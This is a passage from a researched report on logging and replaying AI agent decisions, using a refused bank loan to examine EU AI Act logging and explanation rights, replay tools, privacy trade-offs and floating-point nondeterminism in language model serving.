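The same exemption could outlast the delay. A bank that puts a credit system into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet Article 12. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change. Systems that use language models may soon lose the exemption because providers replace the models so often, but whether a new model counts as a significant design change will depend on the system.

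### How much a log must contain

Article 12 lets the provider decide most of what a log contains. The text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation. The listed purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affected.

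The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it sets none for credit decisions. Logs for biometric identification must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They don't have to record inputs that produced no match.

Technical standards might have filled this gap. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Mahale found that the specification in the European Commission's request for a logging standard is 32 words long. It tells the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover all the elements of Article 12, which itself leaves the details to the standard.

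The draft standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. Mahale couldn't check what it requires because drafts at that stage aren't public. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If the final logging standard requires detailed records of each decision, much of Mahale's criticism will lose its force, although providers can still show compliance in other ways.

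Retention rules add another limit. Providers must keep technical documentation twenty times as long as the minimum period for logs, but the documentation describes how the system's components work together in general, while the log records what happened on a particular day. The duties to keep logs cover only those under a company's control, so when an agent relies on several outside services, no single company has to hold the complete trajectory. Banks must keep AI logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

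The duty to investigate in Article 73 comes closest to requiring a causal account. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it without delay. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* also forbids the provider from altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. A counterfactual rerun on a copy seems to be allowed, since it leaves the original unchanged. But the rule covers alterations made as part of an investigation, and it isn't clear that it would stop a supplier from retiring the model in a routine update. An ordinary loan refusal isn't a serious incident, though a system that discriminated unlawfully against applicants could cause one.

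### What the refused applicant can demand

Suppose the loan applicant lives in an EU country and the bank built its agent on a model rented from another company. The bank is then the deployer because it uses the agent. It is probably also the provider because it developed the agent and put it into service under its own name.

Her rights depend on how the bank made the decision. If no person took part, the GDPR lets her ask the bank for the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ask for a person to review the refusal, and contest it. If a loan officer decided after reading the agent's recommendation, these rights are less certain. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR rights might therefore still apply if the officer merely approves the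 agent's recommendations.

Article 86 is most useful where the GDPR right doesn't apply, because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person makes them. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might tell her that the agent recommended a refusal, that an officer adopted the recommendation, and that the old default and the affordability figure were the main reasons.

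Mahale argues that this duty covers only the system's role and the substance of the decision, not how the system arrived at its output. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should let people challenge decisions effectively. The difference would matter if the agent had relied on her postcode. On Mahale's reading, the bank might describe the officer's reasons and leave out the postcode, and she could hardly challenge the decision effectively without knowing about it.

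Neither right clearly entitles her to the seed, the logits or a rerun with a different postcode. Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, so she can't use it to demand anything from the company that supplied the model, even though that company holds the weights. The GDPR lets her ask the bank for a copy of her personal data, which should include the credit file it used. That file may be the most useful document she can get, since it would show a default that isn't hers.

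Until December 2027, what the bank logs will depend on financial services law, data protection law and its own caution. After that, the AI Act will require a system covered by Article 12 to be capable of logging. Unless the standard goes further, the bank could comply without recording the random draws or the exact version of the rented model. In that case, the applicant would still have her right to an explanation, but no one could replay the decision to check that explanation.

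### The reply that rules need evidence

Supporters of complete records can use this gap to argue that the fourth view depends on theirs. A bank can write a plausible explanation for almost any refusal, and it has little reason to write a true one if nobody can check whether it followed the rule.

For example, the bank might tell the applicant that an officer reviewed her refusal, though the log has no entry for a review. The officer may have skipped it, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of how much of a run the log covers can't distinguish these cases, and suggest that a log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A review that began but never finished would then leave a start marker without an end marker.

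The reply refutes the claim that good rules can replace records. Even Kroll and colleagues' proofs depend on a record, since the bank has to publish its commitment before it makes the decision. But checking a rule may require different evidence from replaying a decision. To judge whether the refusal was justified, an auditor needs the lending policy in force that day, the correct credit history and the name of the officer who could have overruled the agent. A log could support an exact replay but lack the policy and the officer's name, and its credit file might be wrong.

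Defenders of the fourth view can also answer that a stated reason is useful even when nobody can prove that it describes the model's computation. If the bank says it refused the applicant because of a six-year-old default, others can hold it to that reason. The applicant can ask whether the law allows lenders to count defaults that old, and a regulator can ask why the bank approved other people with similar defaults. The regulator can make that comparison only if the other applicants' records still exist.

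Outside banking, those records may be deleted quickly. Once the rules apply, an employer that uses a high-risk AI system to reject job candidates could delete its logs after six months if that period suited the system's purpose and no other law required more. A candidate who complained in the eighth month could find that the provider still had general documentation of the system, but that nobody had a record of what it received or did in her case.

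## Whether a log can hold everything a decision depended on

Even a bank that never deleted a log might be unable to replay the loan refusal, because a log described as "complete" may still lack something the decision depended on. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes a "complete-state journal" for simulated agents that excludes fixed configuration, separate text logs, and the state of the model and its random number generator. The journal may well be complete for its purpose, which is to check that recorded changes to the simulated world follow from one another. A journal like this would not be enough to replay the loan decision deterministically, because that requires a record of the exact weights, input, random draws and serving stack.

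### What a prompt-and-response log lacks

The simplest log keeps only what the user sent and what the system replied. For the loan agent, that means the application and the refusal. Each item missing from this log could spoil a replay in a different way.

| Missing item | In the original run | In a replay a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and routing | The provider added its own instructions and chose which version of the model would answer | The provider has rewritten the instructions and chooses another version |
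| Retrieved documents | The credit file showed an old default | The credit bureau has removed the default |
| Memory | The agent had a saved note that the applicant was between jobs | The note has gone |
| Tool results | The calculator returned £310 a month | The bank has updated its cost-of-living figures, and the calculator returns £290 |
| Time | The agent worked out from the date that she had been in her job for five months | It works out 17 months |
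| Other agents' messages | A fraud-checking agent reported an unconfirmed address | No message arrives |
| Random draws | The noise favoured "decline" | Fresh noise gives "approve" six times in ten |
| Serving stack | One set of hardware and software computed the logits | Another set computes slightly different logits, which can tip a close decision |

The bank can fix much of this by logging more. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder captures requests as they leave for the network, so it stores what the bank's software sent and not just what an agent framework reported. But no recorder on the bank's side can capture what a model provider adds or changes after the request arrives.

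A log of every message can still differ from the model's input. Agents on long tasks often replace their older messages with a summary to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. If the bank logged the full conversation but not the summary, a replay would include instructions that were missing from the model's original input.

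The server can also hold information that isn't in any message. It keeps a KV cache of intermediate results from text it has already processed, to avoid repeating work. In other tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a cache left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request didn't contain the abandoned text. They expect this to happen mainly on servers that keep a session open between requests.

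Software can detect some omissions from a log. The strict replay mode in Nakajima's system fails if part of the agent's code reads the clock, and it identifies the event responsible. The same code passes in the permissive mode.

### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay that matches the original run suggests that the log missed nothing important. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as a phone and an email account. They reran the agents' code without calling a model, then compared the printed outputs, databases and task test results with the originals. With the declared settings, including the seed, 42 runs matched. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

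Most of the mismatches were harmless. With the declared settings, 29 runs failed to match. Of these, 25 first differed in text about when a login expires, and 24 of those 25 still ended with the right databases and test results. The other four of the 29 printed the right outputs and got the right test results but left different data in the phone's database.

One run matched on every check under both methods, but the two reconstructions still differed. The run's code had logged in 20 times. This produced 20 different login tokens (the codes that prove a user has logged in) with the declared settings, but the same token every time with the resets. The original log showed only the first token. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. The first token still worked in the reconstruction with the declared settings but failed in the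 one with the resets.

A replay that matches the original run therefore shows only that the record was sufficient for the checks someone made. The record may still lack information needed for later steps. This is a particular problem for counterfactual reruns, which reconstruct a state and then continue from it.

### Tools that cannot simply run again

Suppose the loan agent also emails the refusal to the applicant and runs a credit search, which leaves a mark on her credit file. A replay that called these tools again would send a second email and leave a second mark, which could affect her next application.

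Recorders avoid this by playing back the stored results. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that plays back everything before a chosen point, restores the agent's files from a saved copy and only then makes a real model call. In *Pollard*, Syed and Silaghi (2026) checked a similar strict mode 155 times and found no outside calls.

Stored results also have gaps. If the email goes out but the database fails before the software records that it was sent, Syed and Silaghi's system cannot determine whether sending it again is safe. They also point out that an old tool result can't recreate the outside world. The bank may have the credit file the bureau sent, but it can't restore the bureau's database to its state that morning.

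Running tools again is reasonable when everything the agent interacts with fits inside a sandbox, an isolated copy where actions do no harm. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, rebuilt software projects in fresh containers and repeated 11,702 recorded commands. The code showing whether a command had succeeded matched the recorded one in 99.99% of cases. This method suits a coding agent much better than a loan agent, because the bank can't copy the credit bureau's system into a container.

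### When the agent leaves the recorded path

A log contains results only for the requests the agent made. If the auditor changes the postcode, the agent might request flood data for the new address, which the log doesn't contain. The replay software can then stop, call the live tool, or have someone supply an invented result. The method in *Repair or Resample?* runs everything after the change live.

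Replay software can also return the wrong stored answer without detecting the error. Chawla and Koul's recorder matches each call by its name and its position among calls with that name. If a rerun requested two credit files in the opposite order, the recorder could return each in place of the other without detecting the swap, because it checks only the number of calls.

Gonuguntla measured how quickly coding agents diverge from a recorded run after a switch to a different model. She restarted runs 30% of the way through with a different model and compared them with runs that continued with the original model.

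| | Different model | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| First action differed from the record | 74–77% | 6–35% |
| Share of remaining recorded states still valid | 3–8% | 27–74% |

She also tested an evaluator that predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own recorded run. The evaluator was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the real result was a success. Five cases is a very small sample, and they come from small models that solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. Replacing the model is also a much bigger change than editing a postcode, so the loan agent might stay on the recorded path for longer.

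An investigator can use recorded results to test the agent's own code up to the change and the model's first response to it. Once the agent makes a tool call that has no recorded result, the investigator needs a live tool or a realistic substitute, and the result may reflect different conditions from those when the bank made its decision.

### A specification for a sufficient log

In a September 2026 draft, Mahale sets out what a company would have to record so that someone could later work out which step of an agent's run caused its decision. He defines four levels. L0, which the AI Act will require, consists of general documentation and whatever events the provider chooses to log. At L1, an investigator can reconstruct the order of steps, which he thinks most monitoring tools already allow. At L2, the investigator can change something in a step and rerun it with the original randomness.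 At L3, the findings should withstand scrutiny from a hostile reader. Twelve requirements, R1 to R12, lead from L0 to L3.

| Level | What the record must include | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1: the identity and order of the steps | The calculator call came after the credit file and used it |
| L1 | R2: the type of each step | Retrieval, tool call, model call |
| L1 | R3: inputs and outputs, or their hashes with the content kept elsewhere | The credit file and the £310 figure |
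| L1 | R4: a versioned rule, with no model call in it, for reading the decision from the run | How the bank's software turns the reply into a refusal |
| L2 | R5: the key from which each step's random draws come | The key that produces the noise values 0.1 and 0.9 |
| L2 | R6: the probabilities at each draw | 60% "approve", 40% "decline" |
| L2 | R7: details of the model and serving stack | Model version, software versions, type of processor |
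| L2 | R8: which tools are safe to run again | The calculator is safe, but the refusal email isn't |
| L2 | R9: the outside information each tool read, and when | The credit file as it stood that morning |
| L3 | R10: the record itself, for as long as the technical documentation | Both survive until a late complaint |
| L3 | R11: a way to join records held by different companies | One reference number shared by bank, bureau and model provider |
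| L3 | R12: the direction of each effect, and how often a derived ratio was undefined | Whether a step pushed towards approval or refusal |

R5 addresses a weakness of ordinary seeds, which fix only the order of the random draws. Suppose the loan agent wrote 40 tokens of notes in an earlier step but writes 55 when the postcode is changed. The decision then gets a draw from 15 places further along the sequence, so a switch to "approve" could be due to chance rather than the postcode. Mahale requires the key for each step to depend only on the run's identifier, the step's number and a counter for repeated samples, so the decision gets the same draws however long the notes are.

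Engineers can do this with no extra effort from the start, but they can't add it afterwards. A bank that rents its model could approximate it by sending a new seed for every step, if the provider accepts one. Even with the key, if the new postcode leads the agent to add a step, the decision's step number changes and so do its random draws.

R6 helps an investigator avoid needless differences between the original run and the changed one. In the earlier example of an applicant who asks for a larger loan, the probabilities of "approve", "refer" and "decline" went from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A fifth of the probability moved, so it is possible to pair the draws in such a way that the two runs agree 80% of the time:

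min(0.5, 0.3) + min(0.2, 0.2) + min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.8

If the sampler lists the options in that order and both runs use the same number between 0 and 1, the runs agree only 60% of the time. Mahale found that with 100,000 options, reusing the number this way could reduce agreement to 0.4% when 82% was possible. He used artificial probabilities rather than a language model's, so the exact figures may not carry over.

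An investigator who has both sets of probabilities can choose the better pairing, which makes comparisons less noisy. But this doesn't show what the bank's sampler would have done, because the sampler doesn't work that way.

R6 requires the most storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, one generated token takes 300 kB, and 10,000 tokens take 3 GB. Mahale would accept a summary of the probabilities, and someone who can still run the model exactly can recompute them. He also says attribution remains possible without R6, but with wider margins of error.

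One argument for simpler logs is that many investigations don't need L2. An L1 record that includes approvals is enough to check whether a person approved the refusal, and comparing approval rates for two postcodes doesn't require the original draws. But an applicant needs L2 to find out whether her own refusal depended on her postcode.

Mahale has not tested the specification on a deployed system, and no provider has tried to meet it. He reasoned out the costs without measuring them. He claims only that such a record makes attribution possible, not accurate. R7 requires a company to record which model and serving stack it used, but none of the twelve requirements makes the company keep them, so a bank could meet all twelve and no longer have the model or stack it needs to replay a decision.

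### What tracing systems record now

There is no agreed way to measure how complete a log is. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing agents. They found no agreed definition of trace completeness or of three related measures, including whether the recorded links between steps are correct. Completeness is especially hard to measure because the log has no record of what is missing. The researchers suggest running an agent in a test system that records everything and comparing the ordinary log with that full record.

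No protection against later edits was reported for the observability and provenance systems in their review, though the selection was not exhaustive. Newer recorders offer more protection. NovaFabric signs its records, and Syed and Silaghi's system links its records in a hash chain.

Newer systems also record more kinds of event. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) records messages, tool calls and results, permission requests and, where available, summaries of the model's reasoning from sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It also keeps Codex's own transcript, because LEDGER's event recorder may miss some tool calls. A language model then arranges the records into a graph that links each claim to its evidence. Kim and colleagues treat the records as evidence and the graph as an interpretation, and an auditor would be right to do the same.

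Shah and Kathrotia go further and log what happens whenever information moves, including when the agent shortens its history, writes to memory or undoes its work. They tested this on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. Their full records identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 10.8% for records in the widely used OpenTelemetry format. They designed the faults and the records together, so the result shows that the records can expose these faults, but not how often they would explain real faults.

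A recorder can also fail while the agent carries on. By default, NovaFabric logs its own errors and never interrupts the agent. This suits a company that wants to keep its service running, but it means an important decision can go ahead with part of its record missing.

### Retired models and divided records

Providers regularly withdraw old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

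A later replay is possible in principle only if the provider keeps the model's weights, but keeping them doesn't give a bank or an applicant access to the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that researchers lose access to retired models and describes making them public again only as a hope. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A court or regulator might persuade a provider to reload an old model for one case, but an exact replay would also need the old serving stack, which a promise to keep the weights doesn't cover.

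The provider may also hold records that the bank lacks, such as which version of the model answered, and it may not keep them for long. Before a court intervened in 2025, OpenAI kept for 30 days the outputs it sent to business customers through its programming interface, according to the software developer Simon Willison. An applicant who complained after two months would have been too late for that part of the record. The AI Act's retention duties may not help, because they cover only logs under a company's own control. Mahale's R11 would at least require the documentation to name who holds each part, but he acknowledges that no provider can meet it alone.

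Storage is a smaller obstacle for text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that, at 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand recorded events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need about half a terabyte, not counting the full text. Agents that work from screenshots need far more, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand events. The log has to store these images because the screen will have changed if they are fetched again later.

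### Privacy

The details that make a log useful for replay also make it sensitive. The bank's log contains the applicant's income, debts and address, and the strictest form of replay needs them exactly as she gave them.

Preserving logs can conflict with privacy, as a copyright case in the United States showed. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, Wang, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported that the New York Times wanted the logs as possible evidence and that OpenAI's chief operating officer called the order an "overreach".

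Deleted chats might have contained more evidence of infringement than the rest, but users had good reason to expect that chats they deleted would disappear.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) summarises the agreement, which required OpenAI to keep preserving older data unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October, OpenAI (2025) said that it was still storing limited data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The judge's instruction mentioned output logs but not model weights or random draws. It suited a dispute about what ChatGPT had written, but would not have let anyone recompute those replies.

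Engineers can reduce the conflict in several ways. Chawla and Koul's recorder removes secrets and personal details before it stores anything. That works for testing software, but a model given "[name]" and "[income]" during replay is not processing the original application. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and put hashes made with a secret key in the main log. This limits who can read the application, but the bank still has to store it.

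Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that deleting personal data can also remove what an auditor needs to check that nobody has altered a log. They suggest protecting the log's structure separately from its contents. The bank could then delete the credit file and keep its hash in the chain, so an auditor could still confirm that no entry was missing or out of order. If the applicant had kept an exact copy of the file, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that the agent had read that version. Without a copy from her or someone else, nobody could replay the decision.

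## Whether the same input gives the same output again

Suppose the bank did keep everything, including the application, the credit file, the weights, the random draws and the serving stack. It could rerun the loan decision on the same machine with the same software and still get different text, only because the machine was busier the first time. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which uses no random draws.

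### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the format has no room for the rest of 1,253.4. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example using 10²⁰, which programmers write as 1e20:

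(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small relative to the large number. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format depends on the order of addition. If the two small numbers come first, the total is about 1.0078, the next number above 1 that BF16 can represent. If 1 comes earlier, the total is exactly 1, because each small number is less than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078 and is lost to rounding. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total. A model adds thousands of products to compute a single internal value, so such differences can arise at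 many points.

### Why the order changes

Some graphics processor routines compute parts of a sum in parallel and add them in whatever order they finish, but a language model normally uses none of these routines to generate text. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits every time, although the processor did the work in parallel. Varying order of addition is still a common explanation for why the same input gives different outputs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper as an example of an explanation that misses the main cause.

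The order changes mainly because a server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and how its routines divide the work depends on the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, on a processor with two cores. If the request is alone, one core adds *a* and *b* while the other adds *c* and *d*, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If three more requests arrive, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, and the sum is computed as ((a + b) + c) + d, which can differ from the first result in its last digits.

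The number of people using a service therefore affects the arithmetic behind each reply. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason nearly all commercial services give varying outputs at temperature 0, and expects the same effect on other kinds of processor. The server would return identical results if it processed an identical batch, but the bank can't see or log other customers' requests, so to the bank they are a hidden input. A provider could in principle record the shape of each batch and rebuild it with dummy requests, but engineers have mostly tried to make the results independent of the batch instead.

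### One thousand runs, eighty texts

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

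Rounding rarely changes a token, because the top two candidates have to be almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another run of the same model under different conditions gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 512-token replies that Llama 3.1 8B generated alone with its replies to the same prompts in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but in most replies the second difference followed almost immediately.

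In the loan case, greedy decoding would approve the application because 2.0 is higher than 1.6. That gap is at least 25 times the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers of this size, so a small rounding difference at the last step would not reverse the decision. Another applicant, with logits of 1.80 and 1.79, could be approved or refused depending on how many other people were using the server. The agent may also write notes before it decides, and a changed word in them could change the logits much more than rounding does.

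### Reasoning models and changes of hardware

Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to produce different outputs from the same input. Yuan and colleagues ran two such models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding under 12 conditions, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. On a contest with 30 maths problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these conditions, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation of its answer length for a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens.

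For Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model of similar size, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. The set-up exaggerates the difference in length because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss and is large enough to reverse many published comparisons between models.

More precise arithmetic reduces the problem. On a larger set of maths problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between conditions in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision can't guarantee a match, but answers still rarely diverged across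 two types of processor. This is useful to a bank because it may have replaced its hardware by the time someone complains.

Variation between runs matters less to someone who needs only a rate, such as a regulator comparing approval rates, because they can average over many runs. Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, running each contest problem 64 times under six conditions. In BF16, the same reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points between conditions, compared with 1.7 points when they used 16 runs.

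### Fixing the order of addition

A server is batch-invariant if the result for a request doesn't depend on which or how many other requests the server processes at the same time. To achieve this, Thinking Machines rewrote the routines for the three language model operations that add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales each token's values using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant routine computes each token's whole sum on one core, even when the batch is so small that other cores sit idle. An ordinary routine would split the sums across the idle cores, which would change the order in which the numbers are added.

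Matrix multiplication computes each output as a sum of products. Standard libraries cut the matrices into blocks whose size depends on the batch size, and sometimes also split the sums. Thinking Machines cut the matrices the same way for every batch size, which made the multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's library.

Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary routine might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, but choose a different number of parts when the server has less spare capacity. The batch-invariant routine fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, it always splits this sum in the same places, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232. It also puts newly computed values into the server's cache before adding,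 so it handles old and new tokens the same way.

With these routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention routine.

### What reproducibility costs now

vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, now offer such a mode, but it can be much slower. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM's batch-invariant routines. The slowdown also affects customers who don't need reproducible replies. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and only one required determinism, SGLang's output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

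Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary fast routines, then periodically checks it by recomputing a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, and generates the rest again. Only requests marked as deterministic need the check, so the system would suit a bank that wants reproducible loan decisions but doesn't mind if its customer-service chats vary. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

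The evidence conflicts on how well LLM-42 works when every request needs the check. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. In Zhao and colleagues' test, however, it was slower than batch-invariant routines, and it had to discard 18% of the tokens it generated with one small model and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second model is a mixture of experts, in which a small network chooses which parts of the model process each token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding difference may change that choice, so that the two runs no longer perform the same computation.

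Their own system, CORUN, processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries while it generates the replies. The ordinary routines therefore always receive batches of the same shape and mostly calculate in the same order, and CORUN adjusts the few that wouldn't. It handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It wastes computation on a quiet server, where a single request may have to share its batch with 255 dummy entries.

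The method that slows generation least so far is probably the one in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving program switches between routines as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that determine these switches and holds them constant. On two models, each running on four processors, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary settings, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Xin and colleagues also found that, without such protection, a change in server load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

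If other deployments can achieve similar figures, speed will no longer be a good reason for a provider to refuse customers reproducible output. The remaining obstacles are coverage and the need to keep the serving stack unchanged.

### What still changes the output

vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes batch invariance as a beta feature. It works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the page lists the models on which the developers have tested it. The developers promise the same output regardless of batch size or the order of requests, but not across different types of processor.

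Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same hardware, software, number format and number of processors sharing the model, because changing any of these can change the arithmetic. Detent's guarantee applies to one deployment and one version of the serving program. Xin and colleagues found that nobody can tell from the source code which routines will agree bit for bit. Two settings of one attention routine disagreed on 31 of 32 outputs for one model, while 18 settings of another routine agreed completely for a different model. An upgrade between the loan decision and the complaint could therefore prevent an exact replay, even if the bank had batch invariance switched on both times.

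Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, proposed a stricter definition of deterministic inference. With a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position both runs reach. They tested this by varying the other requests in the batch, how the server divided a long prompt, whether it generated a reply token by token or read the finished reply back, and whether it reused cached work. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every logit matched.

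| Program and mode | Model | Other requests in the batch | Prompt divided differently | Reply read back | Cached work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | All | All | All | All |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 routine | Llama 3.1 8B | All | All | All | All |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton routine | Llama 3.1 8B | All | All | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
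| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton routine | Gemma 3 4B | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton routine | Gemma 3 4B | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The column on reading back a reply matters for audits because the quickest way to recompute the logits for a logged reply is to feed the whole text through the model at once, which is not how the model originally produced it. SGLang's Triton routine passed every batch test on Llama, but an auditor who used it to read back a reply on the original machine would almost never get the original logits, and might then suspect an accurate log.

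The Gemma results are less damaging than they look, because Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models and a difference in the last digit of one logit fails the test even if the model writes the same text. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. They built their own server, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that it satisfies their definition, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than the default mode of either program.

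### The answer depends on what is compared

Khatchadourian's financial agents also show how much a single system's measured repeatability depends on what is compared. In one task, an agent investigates an alert about a suspicious transaction and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. Over three runs per alert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools every time on all 50 alerts, reached the same decision every time on 82% of them, and called the tools in the same order every time on 44%. A vendor could truthfully report the agent's repeatability as 100%, 82% or 44%, depending on which of these it measured.

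A perfect score can also mean very little. The model Granite 3.3 was scored as repeating its tool calls on 100% of alerts only because it never called a tool.

The sampler's settings also do not predict how repeatable an agent will be. Khatchadourian ran two models locally with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, eight times per alert. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decision and the order of its tool calls on every alert, while GPT-OSS 20B repeated its decision on 86%. He ran Gemini Flash through Google's service and requested temperature 0, and it repeated its decision on 68% of alerts over three runs. Sonnet repeated its decision more often than Gemini Flash, even though he did not request temperature 0 for it.

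The logs recorded a temperature of 0 for Sonnet as well, but the program had never sent that setting to Anthropic, so the model ran at the provider's default. An investigator who trusted the log would have rerun the model at the wrong temperature and could have blamed the serving stack for a difference that came from the sampler.

### Checking a log without an exact match

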